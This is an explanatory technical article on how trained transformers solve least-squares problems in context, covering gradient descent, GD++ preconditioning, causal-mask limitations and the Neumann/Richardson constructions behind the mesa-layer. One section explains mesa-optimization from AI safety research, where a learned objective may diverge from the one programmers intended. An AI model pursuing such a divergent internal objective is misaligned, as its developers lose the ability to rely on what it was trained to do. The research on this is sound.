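# Least-squares solvers inside trained transformers: reconstructing multi-layer and sequence-prediction models, and the mesa-layer

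## What is being reconstructed, and what does one need to know first?

Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, process sequences of items called tokens. Trained transformers show in-context learning, which means that their predictions improve with the examples in the input, although none of the trained weights change. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) starts from the typical case, in which a prompt contains a few worked examples and a query, and the transformer produces the right output for the query. Since 2022, several groups of researchers have trained small transformers on simple numerical tasks and then examined their internals to find out which computation produces the improvement.

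For one family of tasks, their answer is that the early layers turn the context into a regression problem by pairing inputs with targets, and make that problem easier to solve numerically. The later layers then solve it and use the fitted model to predict what comes next.

### Tokens, layers and attention

The networks studied here predict the next token in a sequence. At each position t, the network receives tokens 1 to t and predicts token t+1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error over all positions of many sequences. In a language model, the tokens are fragments of words and the prediction is a probability for each possible fragment. In these experiments, the tokens and predictions are vectors of numbers, and the error is the squared distance between the predicted and actual vectors.

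Each position has its own vector of activations, which passes through the layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it. An early layer can therefore leave an intermediate result for a much later one to use, and researchers can look for such results in the stream, layer by layer.

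Two kinds of layer alternate in a standard transformer. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform each position's vector separately. Attention layers move information between positions, and they do so with three linear maps. From the vector e_i at position i, they compute a key k_i = W_K e_i, a value v_i = W_V e_i and a query q_i = W_Q e_i. The layer then compares the query at position t with the keys at all positions up to t, and adds a weighted sum of the values to e_t. Ordinary softmax attention computes

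Δe_t = Σ_{i≤t} a_i v_i, with a_i = exp(k_iᵀq_t) / Σ_{j≤t} exp(k_jᵀq_t).

The weights a_i are positive and sum to one. If one key matches the query far better than the others, almost all the weight falls on its position and the layer in effect copies a single value. (A full layer runs several such computations, or heads, in parallel and passes each result through an output matrix, which the formulas here leave out.)

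Linear self-attention drops the exponential and the normalization:

Δe_t = Σ_{i≤t} v_i (k_iᵀq_t) = (Σ_{i≤t} v_i k_iᵀ) q_t.

The matrix in brackets on the right depends only on the context, and it acts on the query just as a trained weight matrix would. Each new token adds the term v_t k_tᵀ to it. Researchers call such a matrix fast weights because it is part of the activations and changes as the network reads the sequence. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) stress a practical advantage: memory and compute per token stay constant, while those of softmax attention grow with the length of the sequence. Linear self-attention also interests people trying to reverse-engineer a network, because each layer builds a linear model from the context and applies it to the query, and they can try to identify that model.

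### Fitting a linear map to the context

Suppose a sequence of vectors s_1, ..., s_t in which each observation is roughly a linear function of the one before, so that s_{i+1} ≈ Φ s_i for some unknown matrix Φ. The context then contains t−1 examples of the relationship. Regularized least squares, also known as ridge regression, picks the Φ that minimizes

L_t(Φ) = ½ Σ_{i=1}^{t−1} ‖s_{i+1} − Φ s_i‖² + (1/2λ) ‖Φ‖²,

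where ‖Φ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Φ. The first term measures how badly Φ fits the examples. The second penalizes large entries, with a strength of 1/λ. Early in a sequence there are fewer examples than the problem needs, and infinitely many matrices fit them perfectly; the penalty singles out one. Later on it limits how far noise can pull the estimate about.

Setting the derivative of L_t to zero gives the solution in closed form:

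Φ_t = (Σ_{i=1}^{t−1} s_{i+1} s_iᵀ) A_t⁻¹, with A_t = S_{t−1}S_{t−1}ᵀ + I/λ.

Here S_{t−1} is the matrix whose columns are the past inputs s_1 to s_{t−1}, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction for the next observation is Φ_t s_t.

Gradient descent reaches the same solution gradually. It starts from some initial matrix and repeatedly moves a small distance, set by a step size η, in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Starting from Φ = 0, a single step produces the matrix η Σ s_{i+1} s_iᵀ, and the prediction it yields is

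ŝ_{t+1} = η Σ_{i=1}^{t−1} s_{i+1} (s_iᵀs_t).

This is the formula for linear self-attention, with s_i as the key, η s_{i+1} as the value and s_t as the query. A linear self-attention layer with suitable weights therefore performs one step of gradient descent on the examples in its context. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives explicit weights that do this for regression prompts, and much later work builds on that construction.

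The correspondence holds only if the vector at a position contains both an input and its target, because a layer computes the position's key and value from that same vector. In an ordinary sequence, the token for s_{i+1} contains only s_{i+1}, so an earlier layer must first copy s_i into it. This step is called token binding, and it is the more basic of the two jobs that the reconstructions assign to early layers.

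The other job is preconditioning, which matters because one step of gradient descent is often a poor substitute for the full solution. *Why Momentum Really Works*, an interactive article on optimization, explains why using a quadratic loss, the simplest useful case. Gradient descent on this loss splits into a separate problem for each principal direction. In a direction with curvature c, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηc, where η is the step size.

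Suppose the past inputs are spread ten times as widely along one axis as along a second. Curvature grows with the square of the spread, so the two curvatures might be 1 and 0.01, which makes the loss steep along the first axis and almost flat along the second. The step size has to stay below 2, or the iterates overshoot along the first axis and diverge. With η = 1, the error along the first axis vanishes in one step, but the error along the second shrinks by only 1% per step. The best step size is about 1.98, at which both errors shrink by about 2% per step, so they take some 230 steps to fall to a hundredth of their initial size. The ratio of the curvatures, here 100, is the condition number of the problem.

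Stretching the inputs tenfold along the narrow axis makes both curvatures 1. The valley becomes a round bowl, and one step with η = 1 lands exactly at the bottom. Preconditioning means transforming a problem in this way, so that all directions have equal curvature and gradient descent needs fewer steps.

For least squares on a context, the ideal transformation is already visible in the closed form. The exact prediction is

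Φ_t s_t = Σ_{i=1}^{t−1} s_{i+1} s_iᵀ (A_t⁻¹ s_t),

which is the one-step formula with η = 1 and with A_t⁻¹ s_t in place of s_t. Multiplying by A_t⁻¹ shrinks the query along directions in which past inputs were large and enlarges it, relatively speaking, along directions in which they were small. If the earlier layers could deliver A_t⁻¹ s_t, a single linear self-attention layer would be enough to finish the job. Delivering it is the hard part, because A_t changes with every new observation and the network needs a different inverse at each position.

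### The synthetic task

To test whether trained transformers work like this, researchers needed a task where least squares is a good strategy and where memorization fails. They used linear dynamical systems, processes whose next state is a fixed matrix times the present state, plus noise:

s_{t+1} = W* s_t + noise.

The first vector is random, and W* is a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. Apart from noise, the vectors therefore neither grow nor shrink over the sequence. In the basic version, the vectors have ten dimensions, and most experiments use sequences of 50 observations. The transformer receives these observations and trains only on predicting the next one.

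Every sequence is generated with a freshly sampled W*, so only the context carries information about the current matrix. If all sequences shared one matrix, training could store it in the weights, and the network could predict well from the first observation without learning anything from the context. Because the matrix changes with each sequence, memorizing one cannot minimize the training loss. A ten-dimensional W* has 100 entries, and each pair of neighbouring observations gives ten equations, so without noise ten pairs would normally be enough to determine it. With noise, further pairs still help. A network that has learned to use its context should therefore make large errors at the start of each sequence and smaller ones as it sees more observations.

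In a talk on this work, *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, von Oswald (2023) said the setting is also attractive because a good solution is known in advance. That solution is regularized least squares, solved anew at every position as data arrive, and researchers can compare a trained network with it directly. Least squares is not the only possible strategy for this task, however. It ignores the orthogonality of W*, which a more specialized predictor could exploit. Researchers therefore need experiments to establish whether training produces a least-squares solver.

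The same line of research uses two harder variants. In the partially observed task, a 15-dimensional hidden state follows the linear rule, but the transformer receives only five-dimensional linear observations of that state and has to combine several past observations to predict the next. In the nonlinear task, a small neural network transforms the state before W* multiplies it, so a linear fit to the raw observations is no longer enough.

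All three differ greatly from language, because the observations are continuous vectors instead of words and a short formula generates each sequence. Von Oswald called the setting "toyish" and noted that the work did not really study language models. This simplicity makes a detailed reconstruction feasible, but it also limits how much a successful one can establish about larger systems.

### Why the word "mesa-optimization" comes up

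The research borrows a term from the literature on AI safety. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function. The system must represent that objective explicitly. Ordinary training fits this description, since it searches through possible weights for ones that give a low loss. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and its criterion the base objective. Mesa-optimization occurs when the base optimizer finds a model that is itself an optimizer. The model is then a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses in its own search is the mesa-objective. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".)

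They worried that the two objectives could differ, because programmers specify the base objective but the mesa-objective is whatever training happens to produce. In one of their examples, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and the difference would show only in a maze with blue doors.

On this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so behaviour alone cannot establish it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no optimization algorithm; its designer did the optimizing. This is one reason the reconstructions matter. A transformer whose predictions match those of least squares might be computing them in some other way, and one has to examine the network's internals to find out.

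In the sequence tasks, the base objective is the error in predicting the next observation, averaged over all training sequences. The proposed mesa-objective is L_t, the squared error over the current context plus its penalty, and the proposed search is over linear maps Φ. As early as 2022, von Oswald and colleagues called their trained transformers mesa-optimizers, arguing that the transformers learn models by gradient descent while processing an input. Researchers disagree about whether the term fits.

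### The line of work in brief

In the December 2022 paper by von Oswald and colleagues, each regression prompt contained ten examples (x, y) from a freshly sampled linear map, followed by a query x whose y the network had to predict. In most of the experiments, every token already held an input together with its target, so the network did not have to bind the two itself. Garg and colleagues and Akyürek and colleagues had also trained transformers on random regression problems in 2022, and found that their performance resembled that of standard learning algorithms. The December paper added a test of whether the weights found by training match those of a hand-written gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues proposed that in-context learning in language models works through similar mechanisms, but expected their results on linear attention to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

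The group's follow-up paper appeared in September 2023 and was substantially revised in October 2024. It replaced regression prompts with the sequence-prediction tasks described above, where the network has to form its own pairs of inputs and targets. It also proposed the mesa-layer, an attention layer that outputs the exact regularized least-squares prediction at every position.

The original mesa-layer processed a sequence one step at a time, which made it too slow to train at scale. In June 2025, von Oswald and colleagues presented MesaNet, which uses a version of the layer that processes many positions in parallel. They trained it as a language model at sizes from 140 million to one billion parameters.

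## What did the first reconstructions of deeper transformers find?

The earliest reconstructions used regression prompts in which each token contained both an input x and its label y. On these prompts, a single trained layer of linear self-attention makes the same predictions as one step of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size. Von Oswald and colleagues showed in their December 2022 paper that, after a simple rescaling, the layer's weights also match hand-written weights that implement this step.

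A natural guess is that a transformer with K layers performs K steps of gradient descent. This is possible because a layer can take a step by changing the labels instead of storing the fitted weights. If a step would change the weights of the linear model by ΔW, the layer replaces each label y_i with y_i − ΔW x_i, the part that the model does not yet explain. The next layer takes its step on these new labels. The query token's label starts at 0 and undergoes the same subtraction, so after the last layer it equals the negative of the prediction.

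Trained networks turned out to do better than this.

### Where plain gradient descent fell short

In the basic experiments, each prompt had ten inputs, each with ten random entries between −1 and 1, and the labels contained no noise. Von Oswald and colleagues trained recurrent two-layer models, which apply the same layer twice, and five-layer models in which every layer has its own weights. They compared each model with gradient descent that took as many steps as the model had layers, using step sizes they had tuned.

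They compared the two methods on several measures, averaged over 10,000 fresh problems. These included the loss (the squared error on the query) and the distance between the two methods' predictions. The most informative measure was the cosine similarity between the methods' sensitivities, which are the derivatives of their predictions with respect to the query input. In these networks the prediction is linear in the query, so the sensitivity is the weight vector of the model fitted in context. A cosine of 1 means that both methods have fitted the same linear model, up to scale. Equal losses would be weaker evidence, since two methods can have the same average error but make different predictions.

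Both trained models reached a lower loss than gradient descent. Early in training, their sensitivities aligned well with those of gradient descent, but by the end they aligned much better with those of a variant that von Oswald and colleagues named GD++.

In GD++, each layer takes its gradient step and also changes the inputs:

x ← (I − γXXᵀ)x,

where the columns of X are the inputs in the prompt and γ is a small positive number. The query input changes in the same way. Linear self-attention can do this alongside the gradient step, because the sum Σ x_i (x_iᵀx) equals XXᵀx. The values only have to include the inputs as well as the labels. (XXᵀ sums over the whole prompt, which is harmless when the only prediction comes at the end; next-step prediction needs a different construction, because every position has its own past.)

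The transformation helps by improving the conditioning of the problem. The curvatures of the least-squares loss are the eigenvalues of XXᵀ. Along a principal direction with curvature c, the transformation multiplies the inputs by 1 − γc, so the new curvature is c(1 − γc)². If a problem has two directions, with curvatures 1 and 0.1, then γ = 0.5 changes the curvatures to 0.25 and 0.090, and the condition number falls from 10 to about 2.8. If the next layer uses γ = 2, which is safe now that the inputs are smaller, the curvatures become 0.0625 and 0.061. Because they are almost equal, a single gradient step then nearly reaches the minimum.

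γ can only be so large, because a direction whose curvature equals 1/γ shrinks to zero and the network loses whatever the examples revealed about it. Von Oswald and colleagues read γ off the weights of recurrent two-layer models and found 0.179 for prompts with 10 examples and 0.029 for prompts with 100. Directions would therefore be lost at curvatures of about 5.6 and 34. The largest curvatures in 10,000 sampled problems were below these values, at 4.6 and 17.2.

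This also explains why plain gradient descent did so badly here. Ten random inputs in ten dimensions often barely vary along some direction, and a few steps of plain gradient descent make almost no progress along it. The closed-form solution handles such directions through the inverse of XXᵀ. Up to scale, I − γXXᵀ is the first two terms of a series expansion of that inverse, so each layer contributes a crude piece of it.

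With GD++ as the reference, the recurrent model matched in loss and in sensitivities. A network with weights halfway between the trained and hand-written ones also performed just as well. The five-layer model's behaviour matched almost perfectly once each GD++ step had its own step size and γ. However, most of the five-layer models failed this interpolation test, perhaps because scale factors can shift between layers in ways that the simple rescaling did not undo. The match was also weaker on inputs far outside the training range. The evidence that the five-layer model implements GD++ is therefore mainly behavioural. The evidence is weaker still for models with standard components. Trained models with softmax attention or layer normalization, which rescales each token's activations, performed worse than the reference algorithms and agreed with them less closely.

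### Does GD++ fit only because it has more parameters?

One can object that the researchers adjusted the reconstruction after the fact to make it fit. Gradient descent did not match the trained models, so they added adjustable parameters until something did, and the resulting algorithm was unfamiliar enough to need a new name, GD++. One-layer models also show no trace of GD++, which looks suspicious if it is the better method and training can find it.

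The account predicts this absence. A layer computes its keys, values and queries from the vectors it receives, before it changes them. The transformed inputs can therefore help only a later layer, and a one-layer model has none. The prediction comes from the label entry of the query, which γ does not affect. Changing γ leaves the loss unchanged, so there is no gradient to move γ away from zero. The same holds for the last layer of any deeper model. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* notes this for a three-layer network, whose loss does not depend on the final input transformation.

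The worry about free parameters has more substance, but the reconstruction has far fewer of them than the network it describes. Von Oswald and colleagues count ten additional parameters for five layers, a step size and a γ for each, and the last γ has no effect. With eleven-dimensional tokens, the behaviour of each linear layer depends on two 11 × 11 matrices, which makes 1,210 numbers for five layers. The ten parameters are also the same for every prompt, so they cannot adapt to each of the 10,000 regression problems used in the comparison. Von Oswald and colleagues fitted them with the same training set-up as the transformers. For the recurrent models, they also calculated which γ would give the best condition number, given the range of curvatures in the data. The values in the trained weights were close to that optimum, if slightly below it.

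None of this rules out that some other algorithm with a few tuned numbers would fit equally well. Ruling that out requires either theory or a more direct reading of the weights.

### What theory says about depth

For one layer the theory is nearly complete. Suppose a prompt has n examples, the inputs are Gaussian with variance v_i along the i-th principal direction, and the true weights are equally likely to point anywhere. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent* proves that the best possible linear layer takes one gradient step in which it multiplies direction i by

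1 / ( ((n+1)/n) v_i + (1/n) Σ_k v_k ).

With many examples, this factor is close to 1/v_i, so the layer evens out the curvatures. With few, the second term dominates and shrinks the step, as a regularizer would. If all variances are equal, every direction gets the same factor and the layer performs plain gradient descent. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves that a plain gradient step is optimal in this case with noisy labels, and that the optimum is still a gradient step on least squares when the labels come from a broad family of nonlinear functions.

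This kind of preconditioning is fixed in the trained weights, so it can correct an unevenness that all prompts share but cannot adjust to the inputs of a particular prompt. The random inputs in the 2022 experiments had equal variances, so one layer had no shared unevenness to correct. The unevenness within each prompt came from random sampling, and correcting it requires a transformation that depends on X, which takes a second layer.

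For deeper networks, *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent* shows that the training loss has stationary points at which every layer combines both corrections, a gradient step preconditioned by the inverse covariance and an input transformation governed by a single number. When all variances are equal, this is GD++. The accompanying experiment is relevant to the worry about free parameters because it trained three-layer networks on five-dimensional problems with unequal variances and left the input transformations as free 5 × 5 matrices. Over five runs, these matrices converged to multiples of the identity, and the loss approached zero. However, the experiment prescribed which blocks of the weight matrices could be nonzero. The theorem also covers only certain stationary points, and the paper proves that others can exist.

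In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) prove that every layer of a linear transformer, whatever its weights, holds a prediction that is linear in the query, with coefficients that depend on the context. The architecture therefore guarantees that such a network carries a linear model from layer to layer, so finding one there is not a discovery about training. Training determines only how each layer updates the model, and the evidence for GD++ has to be judged on those updates.

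The same paper explains why the update is so effective. With suitable settings, GD++ solves a least-squares problem with condition number κ to accuracy ε in a number of steps on the order of

log κ + log log(1/ε).

Plain gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to κ log(1/ε). The double logarithm means that each step close to the solution roughly doubles the number of correct digits, as is typical of Newton's method. This may explain the competing interpretation in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) that successive layers follow Newton iterations instead of gradient steps.

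On some regression tasks, though, training finds an algorithm other than GD++. Vladymyrov and colleagues also varied the noise from prompt to prompt, so that the right amount of regularization had to be inferred from the examples. Networks restricted to GD++ behaved like ridge regression with one fixed penalty. Unrestricted linear networks did far better, and with five or more layers they matched or beat a tuned ridge regression that estimated the noise. These networks also shrank the labels by an amount that depended on the labels' size, and took smaller steps when the examples fit a line badly.

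### Intermediate results in the activations

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary transformers, with softmax attention and MLPs, on prompts that presented inputs and labels as separate tokens. Depth again affected which algorithm the models resembled. One-layer models best matched a single gradient step, though not closely. Models with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, and those with eight or more resembled exact least squares.

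To see how the deep models did this, they froze a trained network and trained small auxiliary models, called probes, to recover two quantities from its activations. The first was Xᵀy, the sum of all inputs weighted by their labels (X has one input per row). The second was the least-squares weight vector. The probes could recover Xᵀy from around layer 7, but the weight vector only from around layer 12. As a control, they probed a network trained on a task with one fixed weight vector, which leaves nothing to learn from the context, and recovered Xᵀy much less well.

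The order fits a network that first gathers statistics and then solves for the weights, but it does not identify the algorithm, because both the closed-form solution and gradient descent from zero begin by computing Xᵀy. A successful probe also does not prove that the network uses the information the probe finds. Probes with a hidden layer did better than linear ones, so the network encodes these quantities less linearly than the hand-written constructions do. Akyürek and colleagues called the evidence preliminary.

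### What later work has added

These early results date from 2022 to 2024. The most direct follow-up is *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* by Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025). They trained linear transformers to fill in the missing block of a matrix, which is regression when the block is a single number. They then simplified the trained weights step by step, checking that performance did not suffer, and found that one attention head per layer and three numbers per head were enough. In the single-number case, the resulting update rule is GD++.

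Lutz and colleagues give the best answer so far to the free-parameter objection. The three numbers differ between layers only because the scale of the data does. Once that scale is corrected for, two constants hold throughout the network, about 1 for the input transformation and about 1.9 for the prediction. The extracted algorithm also reproduced the activations after every layer, with a mean squared difference of at most about 0.0005, which would not be expected if it had only been tuned to imitate the final output.

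Later work also supports the division between fixed and prompt-dependent preconditioning. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) analysed deep linear attention in the limit of large dimensions. Extra depth helps only with short contexts when all prompts share one covariance, but it helps greatly even with unlimited context when the covariance changes from prompt to prompt, because no fixed preconditioner can suit every prompt.

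Other architectures learn other algorithms. In *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), a softmax layer trained on classification prompts learns a gradient step on a nonlinear model, with settings that adapt to the context. Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, study a single linear layer that outputs successive estimates of the regression weights as new tokens. They train it first to imitate gradient descent and then to get every estimate close to the true weights. They prove that, with a special initialization and one block of weights frozen, the layer learns to approximate the Heavy-Ball method, which speeds up gradient descent by adding a fraction of the previous step to each new one. GD++ would not have worked in this design because every pass starts from the original inputs, so a transformation of them would be lost before the next step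 could use it.

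## How can a stack of attention layers solve least squares at every time step?

The regression prompts of 2022 required only one prediction, at the end. Next-step prediction is harder because each position has its own least-squares problem. The network must solve all of them in one pass with the same weights, and a causal mask prevents each position from attending to later positions.

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) gives hand-written weights for two ways to solve least squares at every time step. In Proposition 1, one layer takes one gradient step, while in Proposition 2, many layers approach the exact solution.

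### One gradient step at every position

Proposition 1 assumes tokens made of three blocks:

e_t = [Φ₀s_t, s_t, s_{t−1}].

Φ₀ is an initial model shared by all sequences, so the first block holds an initial prediction of s_{t+1}. The other two blocks hold a target, s_t, and the input that goes with it, s_{t−1}. (In an ordinary sequence, token binding would have to come first.)

A linear attention head depends on its weights only through two matrix products. W_KᵀW_Q determines how strongly position t reads from position i. PW_V, where P is the output matrix, determines what it reads and where the result goes. With semicolons separating the rows of blocks, the construction sets

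W_KᵀW_Q = [0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0; 0, I, 0]

PW_V = [0, ηI, −ηΦ₀; 0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0].

The first product compares the input stored at position i with the current observation at position t, which gives the attention score s_{i−1}ᵀs_t. The second turns token i into η(s_i − Φ₀s_{i−1}), the initial model's error on that example times the step size, and writes it into the first block. Summed over the positions up to t, this comes to

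η Σ_{i=2}^{t} (s_i − Φ₀s_{i−1}) s_{i−1}ᵀs_t = −η ∇L_t(Φ₀) s_t,

where L_t is the squared error without its penalty. The first block already contains Φ₀s_t, so after the layer has added its output, the block contains (Φ₀ − η∇L_t(Φ₀))s_t. This is the prediction of a model that has taken one gradient step on all t−1 examples.

The causal mask limits the sum at position t to positions up to t, so position t receives the gradient of L_t, the loss on its own past. One set of weights therefore computes a different gradient step at every position in parallel.

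### Why one step size cannot serve every sequence

Take observations that are single numbers and start from Φ₀ = 0. In the sequence 1, 0.5, 0.25, each number is half the one before, so the right coefficient is 0.5. One gradient step gives

η(0.5 · 1 + 0.25 · 0.5) = 0.625η,

which is exactly 0.5 for η = 0.8. Now double every number. The sequence 2, 1, 0.5 follows the same rule, but the same layer arrives at a coefficient of 0.8 · 2.5 = 2.0. It predicts 1.0 as the next observation, and the right answer is 0.25.

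The exact solution avoids this because it divides by the sum of the squared inputs, which is 1.25 for the first sequence and 5 for the second. The right step sizes η are therefore 0.8 and 0.2. The right step size also changes within a sequence. At the second observation of 1, 0.5, 0.25, only the pair (1, 0.5) is available, so η would have to be 1. With vectors, poor conditioning adds to the problem.

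A longer context does not fix the problem. In *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers*, Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied sequences in which each number is w times the previous one plus noise, with w between 0 and 1. They proved that for a class of one-layer linear transformers, the worst-case error over w stays above a positive constant however long the sequence gets, even though the layer averages over the context instead of summing.

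The observations in such a system settle to a variance of σ²/(1−w²), where σ² is the variance of the noise, and the right step size is the inverse of that variance. It thus depends on w, which is the number the layer is supposed to infer. For w = 0.5 the variance is 1.33σ², and for w = 0.9 it is 5.26σ². A step size that suits the first system makes the coefficient of the second about four times too large. Regression prompts with independent inputs avoid this difficulty, because a fixed correction suits all tasks. (The theorem covers noisy systems that contract, so it does not directly apply to the orthogonal matrices of the main synthetic task.)

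### What goes wrong when such layers are stacked

Under a causal mask, adding layers to take more gradient steps, one per layer, produces a different and worse algorithm.

The construction in Proposition 1 can compute the errors s_i − Φ₀s_{i−1} because all positions share Φ₀, which the weights can store. After one layer, each position has its own model. For a second full-batch step, position t needs its own model's errors on all earlier examples. The earlier positions cannot supply these because they hold only the errors of their own models, which were fitted to fewer examples.

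Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, analysed such a stack for regression prompts whose tokens hold an input x_j and its label y_j. Let w_j be the model at position j. Each causal layer then makes the update

w_j ← w_j + η Σ_{i≤j} (y_i − w_i x_i) x_iᵀ.

Gradient descent would have w_j inside the sum where this formula has w_i. Ding and colleagues proved that, with a suitable step size, the models converge as the number of layers grows, but usually not to the least-squares solution. They converge to the result of a single pass of online gradient descent, which goes through the examples in order and never returns to an earlier one:

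w_j = w_{j−1} + (y_j − w_{j−1}x_j) x_jᵀ / ‖x_j‖².

At each example, this rule changes the model just enough to fit that example exactly. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1), and the context consists of x = (1, 0) with y = 1 and x = (1, 1) with y = 2. The first example moves the model from zero to (1, 0). The model then predicts 1 for the second example, and correcting this error moves it to (1.5, 0.5). It now fits the second example but no longer the first, for which it predicts 1.5. Least squares would recover the true weights, but adding more layers of this kind would not, however many were added. Noise adds further error, because the limiting model fits the latest example exactly, including its noise.

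Ding and colleagues tested hand-written weights on 16-dimensional inputs with 40 noiseless examples. With causal attention, the error on new queries stayed above 0.1 however many layers they used. When all examples could attend to each other, the error kept falling by a constant factor per layer. Even in the limit of infinite depth, the causal version needed more than 100 examples to bring the error below 0.01. Dividing each position's step by the number of examples it had seen only slowed convergence.

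Trained networks did better than this. Ding and colleagues trained 24-layer softmax transformers on the same kind of problem. With separate weights in each layer, these reached an error of 0.016 with causal attention and 0.0025 with full attention among the examples. The causal mask still increased the error, but 0.016 is far below the level at which the hand-written stack got stuck, so training probably found something better than repeating the construction in Proposition 1. Causal networks that shared weights across layers, as the hand-written stack does, had errors of 0.19 or 0.05, depending on whether the training loss included an extra penalty on the outputs.

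### Transforming the query instead

Proposition 2 avoids the bias by leaving the examples alone and working on the query. Since one gradient step is enough once A_t⁻¹s_t replaces s_t as the query, the earlier layers only need to find the vector x that solves A_t x = s_t. They can approach it with the iteration

x_{k+1} = s_t + (I − A_t)x_k.

If the iteration settles at some x, then x = s_t + x − A_t x, and hence A_t x = s_t. Starting from x_0 = s_t, k rounds produce

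x_k = s_t + (I − A_t)s_t + (I − A_t)²s_t + ... + (I − A_t)ᵏs_t.

These are the first terms of the Neumann series, the matrix version of the geometric series 1/a = 1 + (1−a) + (1−a)² + ⋯.

Linear attention suits this iteration because the product with A_t is a sum over the context:

A_t x_k = Σ_{i=1}^{t−1} s_i (s_iᵀx_k) + x_k/λ.

The sum is linear attention with s_i as both key and value and x_k as the query. The other terms of the iteration involve only position t's own vector, so a linear map applied to each position separately can add them. Cole and colleagues place such a map after every attention layer.

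Each token can have four blocks, [0, x_k, s_t, s_{t−1}], with the first left free for the prediction. Initially x_0 = s_t, so the token is [0, s_t, s_t, s_{t−1}], which von Oswald and colleagues also used as input to a six-layer linear network. In each iteration layer, an identity block in W_KᵀW_Q takes the dot product of the stored input s_{i−1} with x_k, and a −I block in PW_V subtracts s_{i−1}, scaled by that dot product, from x_k. The last layer writes Σ s_{i+1}(s_iᵀx_k) into the free block, as in Proposition 1 with Φ₀ = 0 and η = 1, but with x_k as the query.

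(Readers who compare this with the paper will find that its Methods section omits the constant term s_t from the iteration and prints the two weight blocks in each other's places. Without the constant term, the iteration does not lead to A_t⁻¹s_t. An appendix on the mesa-layer has the correct form.)

This stack has no causal bias because its layers change only the query. The keys and values remain the original observations, so position t never uses another position's intermediate result. GD++ would lack this advantage because it transforms the stored inputs.

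### When the iteration converges

Each round multiplies the remaining error by I − A_t, so the error is certain to shrink only if every eigenvalue of A_t lies between 0 and 2. The penalty keeps the eigenvalues above 0, but nothing keeps them below 2.

With the penalty set to zero for simplicity, the two example sequences show both outcomes. For 1, 0.5, 0.25, A_t is 1.25 and the solution is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. The iterates 0.25, 0.1875, 0.2031 and 0.1992 converge to it quickly. For 2, 1, 0.5, A_t is 5 and the solution is 0.1, but the iterates 0.5, −1.5 and 6.5 keep growing in magnitude.

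The cure is to scale the correction with a step size α:

x_{k+1} = x_k + α(s_t − A_t x_k).

This is the Richardson iteration, and it converges if α is positive and smaller than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of A_t. With α = 0.32, each round multiplies the error by 0.6 for both sequences. Starting from x_0 = 0, six rounds and the final layer give a coefficient of 0.477 for both, close to the correct 0.5, whereas the single gradient step gave 0.5 and 2.0. A fixed α can therefore work for sequences of different scales, as long as it is small enough for the largest. If α suits a sequence poorly, the iteration requires more layers to get close to the correct answer, but a single step with a poor η has no later layers to correct its error.

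It is hard to choose a single α for long contexts, because the eigenvalues of A_t grow as inputs accumulate. In the ten-dimensional task without noise, their average rises from about 1 to nearly 50 over a sequence of 50 observations. An α small enough for the end of the sequence makes progress very slow at the beginning. Plain linear attention has no normalization to correct for this growth. Von Oswald and colleagues note in their appendix that the matrix has to be normalized by its operator norm, here its largest eigenvalue. Cole and colleagues divide the attention sums by t, which keeps the eigenvalues from growing with the context.

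At the beginning of a sequence, there are fewer past inputs than dimensions, and only the penalty makes A_t invertible. The iteration may converge very slowly along directions orthogonal to every past input. This doesn't affect the output, because the final layer multiplies x_k by the past inputs, which removes its components along these directions.

### The same result as gradient descent

Proposition 2 may look like a departure from gradient descent, because most of its layers never touch the model Φ. In fact, the Richardson version gives the same predictions as ordinary gradient descent. Let B = Σ s_{i+1}s_iᵀ. The gradient of the regularized loss L_t is ΦA_t − B, so K steps of size α from Φ = 0 produce

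Φ_K = αB [I + (I − αA_t) + ... + (I − αA_t)^{K−1}].

Starting from x_0 = 0, K rounds of Richardson iteration produce the same bracket, applied to αs_t. The final layer multiplies the result by B, which gives Φ_K s_t exactly. Gradient descent builds the matrix Φ_K and then applies it to s_t. The construction in Proposition 2 avoids forming the matrix by applying its factors to s_t one at a time.

The first round starts from zero and only rescales s_t, so it needs no attention. K attention layers are therefore enough for K full-batch gradient steps at every position. Stacking copies of Proposition 1 does not achieve this. The earlier layers also perform gradient descent themselves, on the function ½xᵀA_t x − s_tᵀx, which is minimized at x = A_t⁻¹s_t.

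Cole and colleagues studied noisy systems whose matrices have all their eigenvalues strictly between 0 and 1. They proved that a linear transformer with on the order of log T layers can reach a squared error on the order of log(T)/T after T observations, for every system in the class. The error of exact least squares falls roughly as 1/T, and the Richardson error shrinks by a constant factor per layer, so about log T layers bring it down to the same level. Von Oswald and colleagues had given no such guarantee. Cole and colleagues left open whether a fixed number of layers could do as well.

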